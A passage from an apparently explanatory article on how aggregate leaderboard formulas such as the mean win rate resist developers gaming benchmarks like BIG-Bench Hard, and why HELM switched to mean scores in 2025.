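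The medians mostly describe models far from first place, but developers with models near the top have the best chance of cheating successfully. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough for 0.98% of models under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. For these models, the mean win rate still resists cheating better than the arithmetic mean, but it is no longer the most resistant formula. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, but this offers little practical protection, since they solved the problem exactly for both suites.

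A publisher has to weigh an aggregate score's resistance to gaming against its other faults. HELM first used the mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics. In 2025 it chose the mean score for its Capabilities leaderboard, because a win rate depends on which other models are present and can change a lot after a small change in scores. A publisher could solve the first problem by calculating win rates against a fixed list of models, but small changes in scores could still change the win rates a lot, especially on saturated tasks.
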